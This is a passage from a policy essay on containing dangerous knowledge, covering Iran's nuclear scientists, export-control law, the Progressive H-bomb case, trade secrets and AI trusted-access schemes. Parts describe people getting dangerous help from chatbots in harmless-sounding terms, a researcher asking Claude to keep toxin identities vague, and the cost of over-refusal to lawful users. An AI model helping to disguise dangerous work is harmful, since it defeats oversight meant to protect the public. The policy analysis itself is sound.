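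The Institute for Science and International Security makes the strongest case that the killings mattered. The weapons programme was so secret that perhaps only a few people knew how all its parts were meant to work together. Eleven of the dead were on a list the Israeli military published. All had links to the organisation behind the weapons work, and six had been senior managers there. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, threatened scientists who might take over and offered rewards to informants. Six earlier killings had been isolated attacks from which Iran could recover.

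Nine of those eleven had worked on a weapons project that officially ended in 2003 or 2004. If their skill had faded by 20% a year since then, only about 1% would have been left by 2025. Israel evidently thought they still knew much more than that, presumably because they had gone on working and teaching. For active experts like these, the harm model's 20% rate is much too high.

Iran had also prepared for losses. Records from 2003 that the institute quotes show that the project's leaders planned to document their past work and keep their best staff. According to PBS's *Strike on Iran*, the victims were mostly older scientists, and Iran had been training others for a decade or more. Documents and training do not fully replace forty years of experience, as the laser builders discovered, but they give a successor a much better start.

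Later estimates of the damage vary widely. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* reports an Israeli assessment that the 2025 attacks set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by "many years". Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that American intelligence thought before the war that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards put the time at nine months to a year. This implies that all the attacks together, including those on the enrichment plants, caused a delay of roughly six months.

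The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and the killings spread to junior scientists. Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war* quotes an Israeli security source who counted libraries, archives and "the ranks that could replace them" among the targets. But the American estimate was unchanged in May. The nuclear specialist Nicole Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran could still make a weapon within one to two years of the war's end if its leaders chose to.

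The unchanged estimate does not show that the later killings achieved nothing, because a count of months to a first bomb depends heavily on uranium and machinery and may barely change when experienced designers are lost. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, by Vilches Arguello, describes a May 2026 assessment in which Albright's institute found a major setback.

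More recent comments, by contrast, tend to suggest that Iran has kept its expertise. In July 2026, the former Israeli security official Avner Vilan said Iran still had the expertise to continue, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reported that Iran's delegation to the UN nuclear agency insisted in September that no amount of force could destroy its capabilities. Iran has an obvious reason to say so, but Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, largely agrees. He told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran has all the people and knowledge it needs, and that the military damage may delay it by only two or three years.

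Israel probably destroyed some experience that Iran will take years to replace, but left enough for Iran to replace it. The killings may also have made the survivors more willing to build a bomb. After an earlier assassination, in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered higher enrichment and threatened to reduce inspections. Ynet quotes Sima Shine, a former head of research at Israel's intelligence agency Mossad, who said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now consider nuclear weapons necessary.

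### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

An AI tutor is more useful than Fuchs's sketch because, like an experienced visitor, it can answer questions when something goes wrong. Dennis describes how laboratories in the 1930s struggled to build the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from published papers, and how one hired a graduate from the inventor's group to ensure success. If a chatbot could do that graduate's job, much of the protection that tacit knowledge provides would disappear.

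Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it can. In the 2024 interview, she argued that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. The best recent evidence for her view is the 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, however, presents evidence that newer models give accurate guidance on difficult virology. If they do, much of the knowledge experts call tacit may only be unwritten, and a model can put it into words. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a forum post about Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also disputes her optimism that the barriers will survive future progress in biotechnology.

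These findings are compatible, because a model can give correct guidance that a novice can't follow. Someone whose laser doesn't work may never think to mention the wire, and a chatbot that can't see the bench may never prompt them to. Better models probably will, so this part of the barrier looks temporary. Hands-on practice is harder to replace, at least until machines do more of the laboratory work.

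AI could also make it easier to get help in secret. A member of a group like Aum who got stuck could not consult an outside expert without risking exposure, but might ask a chatbot in harmless-sounding terms. The provider would then have a record of the conversation, which would partly offset the danger if someone reviewed it.

Ending this coaching does the most good early in a long project, before the user can work alone, but at that stage the user's questions may still look like an ordinary student's.

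### Containing people whom an AI has taught

States have had some success in containing nuclear knowledge because they usually know who has it. Fifty American weapons designers are few enough for a government to employ, watch and protect. Far more people can learn from a popular AI model. If one in 10,000 of a model's 200 million users were dangerous, a government would have to find 20,000 people, many of them using false names or stolen access keys. It could not offer them all research grants, and it would often have no legal grounds to restrict someone who had only asked questions.

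Materials are the other reason containment has worked. Iran still has about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Arab News suggests that seriously delaying its programme may now require destroying or removing that stockpile. Iranian scientists would keep their knowledge but could do much less with it. There are fewer opportunities to restrict biological work in this way, though it still requires a laboratory, supplies and usually other people.

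Someone who has learned to break into computers needs only a laptop and an internet connection. Governments can't ration either, so the main way to make that knowledge less dangerous is to fix the software it applies to. Those fixes do little to limit a general skill at finding flaws. Hacking knowledge is therefore harder to contain than knowledge of nuclear physics, even though the physics could contribute to far greater harm.

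## How law and access rules treat what cannot be taken back

Because governments can do little about people who already know something dangerous, much of the relevant law applies before anyone learns it. One example is the United States' "deemed export" rule for technology with both civilian and military uses. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a foreign engineer, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, even if neither the design nor the engineer leaves the building.

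### Licences for showing and telling

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the deemed export system. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company releases technology when it lets a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or when it passes the information on in speech or writing. The company needs a licence beforehand if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023). The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) explains that the rule applies this early because someone who learns something in the United States can readily carry it abroad.

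The regulation treats knowledge more strictly than tools. It covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run. A foreign engineer in California may therefore be free to use a program even if the employer is not allowed to reveal how it works. Shevlane's case for structured access to AI models depends on much the same distinction.

BIS also exempts published information, the results of fundamental research and the content of ordinary university courses. This resembles the earlier premise that teaching counts only for what it adds to public knowledge, but publication is a crude test of what teaching adds. A chatbot that assembled a dangerous procedure from published papers might well be exempt, though finding and combining the papers may be exactly the help a novice needs.

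The rule's record is weak. *Export Controls* (2011), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Commerce Department licensed transfers to 3,178 people from 13 countries of concern between 2004 and 2009. In the same years, the government approved skilled-work visas in technical fields for about 1.05 million people from those countries. Not all of them needed a licence, but Commerce did little to identify those who did. The number of visa applications it screened fell from 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009. In 2006 it started a programme to check that licence holders were following their conditions, but dropped it after 2007. It fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, an average of roughly $164,000 each.

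Some of the burden fell on people who were trying to comply. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences on the department's advice, and Commerce processed them over 17 months before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

The advisory committee concluded that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose". It wanted strict protection for a few highly sensitive military technologies and much less for everything else, because a country that restricts access to its own research also loses access to the larger amount of research done abroad.

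The government later gave up part of the rule for a similar reason. When it restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it let American companies keep showing that technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. Officials feared that licensing would slow innovation, and relied partly on the companies' internal controls, which BIS did not test. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China. BIS had declined to draw up a plan to reduce that risk, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

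The same audit checked 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found that none of them broke the regulations. Licensing officers seem to handle the cases they see properly, so the main weakness is probably the disclosures that never reach them. An AI company has an advantage because it can inspect conversations that a government would never hear about. But Commerce licensed only about 530 people a year from the 13 countries, while a popular AI model has hundreds of millions of users, too many for anyone to review each dangerous lesson by hand.

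### The magazine that printed the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data about atomic weapons if they have reason to believe that the data will injure the United States or help a foreign country. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* explains that such data is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources.

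In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He accepted that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he worried that it would save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from blind alleys. He gave the example of a French team in the late 1930s that left an elementary step out of its equation for a chain reaction, a mistake other physicists missed for about a year. This modest claim about uplift fits the evidence that written designs shorten a weapons project but don't replace practical skill.

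Warren found some concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise which ones mattered. Bostrom later called the risk of drawing attention to such facts an attention hazard.

The judge then compared the two mistakes he could make and found a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, and nobody could restore the lives lost.

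Warren made the irreversibility argument without estimating how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. If such a war is a billion times worse than losing a magazine article, the earlier threshold of $b/H$ means that a one-in-a-billion chance of war is enough to justify a ban, and almost all technical writing about weapons could be banned.

The order failed within months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, which arguably confirmed that the sources were accurate, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, about eight months after the judge first stopped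 it.

The Federation of American Scientists told the court that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. It urged the two sides to settle the matter between themselves. Much of the control over dangerous biology in AI models now works in roughly that way, through rules the companies write.

### Trade secrets and who will spread them

Companies that lose a secret can also ask a court to act before trial. They generally have to show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. In 1984 a federal appeals court remarked that a trade secret "once lost, is lost forever", and some judges took this to mean that the harm is always irreparable.

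The Second Circuit's *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009) concerned brakes for the New York subway. Wabtec had made the brakes under a licence that ended in 2005, and then tried to develop its own version. Its first attempt produced no usable drawings. For the second, it gave a key role to Roland Moore, an employee who had often handled the design owner's drawings. Wabtec lost its right to use the design when the licence ended, but Moore still knew a good deal about it.

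The appeals court agreed that Wabtec had probably misused the secrets but cancelled the order against the company. It reasoned that someone who is about to spread a secret may do irreparable harm, while someone who only wants to profit from it has a reason to keep it quiet and can usually pay for the damage later. In the harm model's terms, the court cared most about $t$, the rate at which people pass knowledge on.

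That distinction is also useful in cases of misuse, though a criminal can seldom pay for the damage. An attacker who knows of an unreported software flaw has a reason to keep it private, since wider use would lead to a fix. Mirai's creator had a reason to publish its code, which is still in circulation.

When a secret is about to spread, the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning its holder, though "only in extraordinary circumstances". IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) calls this the most controversial part of the 2016 law that introduced it. The article includes advice that applicants should stress any computer skills that would help the other side hide or distribute the material quickly.

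Early action also means acting on incomplete evidence. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, accused its rival EOFlow of hiring former employees who had kept confidential documents. The trial court first restrained EOFlow in August 2023 and issued a preliminary injunction in October, which the appeals court reversed in June 2024 (Federal Circuit, 2024). Crouch (2024), in *Trade Secret Misappropriation Preliminary Injunction Reversed*, explains that the trial judge had defined the secrets too broadly and had not adequately considered the public interest or whether the harm was irreparable.

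### Admitting first and removing later

The provider of a hosted model can give someone access, monitor what they do and remove them. A government can use that power too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order applied to a service that people were already using, and the government lifted it 18 days later. An order to stop showing people a weapon design would not have removed the knowledge from those who had already seen it.

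Export law has a smaller version of the same power. Some software needs a licence key that its maker must renew. Since December 2024, the maker may need permission before sending a foreign buyer the next key if the government places that buyer on its restricted list. The buyer still has the program but may be unable to keep using it.

Trusted access gives a sensitive capability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and those users can be removed later. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why a filter that reads only the request is not enough. A vaccine researcher and a person who wants to help a virus escape the immune system both need to know which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. They might ask in the same words, and any explanation they add could be invented, so the provider needs information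 about the user from another source.

| Step | What the provider does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Confirms who the user is and where they work | Someone steals or borrows a verified account |
| Stated purpose | Asks what the capability is for | A plausible purpose conceals another one |
| Tiered capability | Unlocks only what that work requires | The same tier serves vaccine and weapons research |
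| Logging | Keeps a record of use and reviews it | Nobody reads the record |
| Removal | Ends access and refuses the person if they reapply | The user keeps what they learned and saved |

Wybitul proposes starting with two tiers. Ordinary programming and everyday questions would need no check. Advanced biology, chemical synthesis and advanced hacking would need an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. An unverified user who made a clearly high-risk request would be refused and told which credentials are missing. In a borderline case, the model would answer and the provider would review the exchange later. Wybitul did not test these proposals on users.

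AI companies now run similar schemes. Anthropic introduced three tiers for security professionals in October 2026 and released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less voluntary example, since the US government asked the company to limit it to vetted partners.

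Anthropic's case for vetting is strongest in biology. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and then design improved versions. The stated aim was new painkillers, but the atlas also included toxins that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company could not tell from the requests whether either scientist meant harm, and does not allege that they did.

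In September 2026, Anthropic concluded from cases like these that the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes. It wants evidence about both the account and the institution behind it, and wants providers to keep enough data to notice misuse. The life-sciences platform that returned within days of its ban had reached Claude through a service that kept no record of what users typed, and its researchers continued to do so after the ban. The cases are good evidence that filters alone fail, but they do not show how well vetting works.

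### Why a verified identity makes removal last

A banned user can replace an email address in minutes but would need much longer to replace a confirmed position at a recognised laboratory. In the earlier calculation, a user whose accounts each lasted three weeks, with three-day gaps between them, had access 87.5% of the time. If a new verified identity took six months to obtain, that share would fall to about 10%, even if the provider took just as long to notice the misuse. The six-month figure is invented, and stealing an account would shorten the wait.

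Verification can also make a ban more serious. A scientist who loses access under their own name may have to explain this to an employer, and if the provider shares the name with other companies, they can block the scientist too. Such sharing would also make a mistaken ban much worse.

Access that expires by default ends even for a misuser whom nobody has caught, whereas an ordinary ban depends entirely on detection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by RUSI with support from Google, covers the outside experts who test AI models for safety, some of whom need deeper access than any customer. The report lists "access persistence" among seven security risks and recommends granting people the least access they need, for a limited time.

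None of these checks helps much when the institution is the problem. The chikungunya grant application named a military research institute, and several of the scientists in Anthropic's other cases had real posts in state-supported programmes. Confirming their employment would have told the provider who they were, but someone would still have had to decide whether to trust their employer. Abdul Qadeer Khan also had a legitimate job when he learned about uranium enrichment.

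A vetted virologist is also the sort of user most likely to understand and remember what the model explains. Giving such a user trusted access to advanced teaching is therefore rather like granting a deemed export licence, and the provider has to get the decision right at the start. The provider has more chance to correct a mistake if the access is to an agent that does the work for the user.

### The same switch and lawful users

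A provider that can cut off a misuser has the same power over every other user. That power was the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

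*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority in the September appeals court ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

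The worry behind the designation is reasonable, whether or not the designation itself is. An army that relies on a hosted model has to consider that the supplier might change or withdraw it during a war. The obvious remedy is for the army to hold its own copy, but then the supplier would also lose its power to stop misuse. In June the US Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to switch off two models within hours, but by September the Pentagon was treating the company's control over its models as a danger.

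Ordinary customers have less bargaining power than the Pentagon. Greenberg Traurig says the June shutdown could disrupt work even at companies whose American staff raised no access issue. Many had connected the models to sales systems, programming tools or automated agents. The firm advised them to trace every connection, and to check their contracts and data rules before switching to another model.

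The experiments on skill strengthen this objection, because a lawful user who has come to depend on the service loses as much ability when it is cut off as an unskilled criminal does.

The two-period example can include this cost. Suppose that the provider wrongly withdraws the service from a harmless user with probability $w$, and that the disruption costs the user $c$ on top of the lost benefit. With $b=1$, $q=0.1$ and $H=15$, the value of permitting the service becomes

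$$0.4 - 0.9\,w\,(1+c)$$

If $w$ is 10% and the user can switch to something else without loss, the value falls only to 0.31. If the disruption does three times as much harm as a normal period does good, the value falls to 0.04. Providing the service is then still much better than teaching, which has a value of $-1$, but hardly better than refusing everyone. Providers can reduce the harm by giving notice, offering a weaker model in the meantime and hearing appeals quickly, although notice doesn't help when the user is an attacker.

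Withholding knowledge rather than services also has drawbacks. The deemed export rule delayed the National Institutes of Health, and American officials thought applying it to chip technology would hurt their own industry. Lawful users benefit from knowledge being permanent, because a nurse or a programmer who has learned something can keep using it whatever the provider or the government decides. Withholding that knowledge keeps them dependent on whoever runs the service.

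Statistics on misuse leave out both kinds of harm to legitimate work. Anthropic's figures include banned accounts and successful appeals, but not the work people lost while they waited. The export figures include fines and licences, but not the engineers companies did not hire because a licence seemed too much trouble. A policy that stops one visible attack by preventing a thousand useful projects will look like a success in both sets of records. Providers could measure some of what is missing by publishing how many people apply for trusted access, how many they refuse and how long the others wait. People who never applied because they expected a refusal would be much harder to count.
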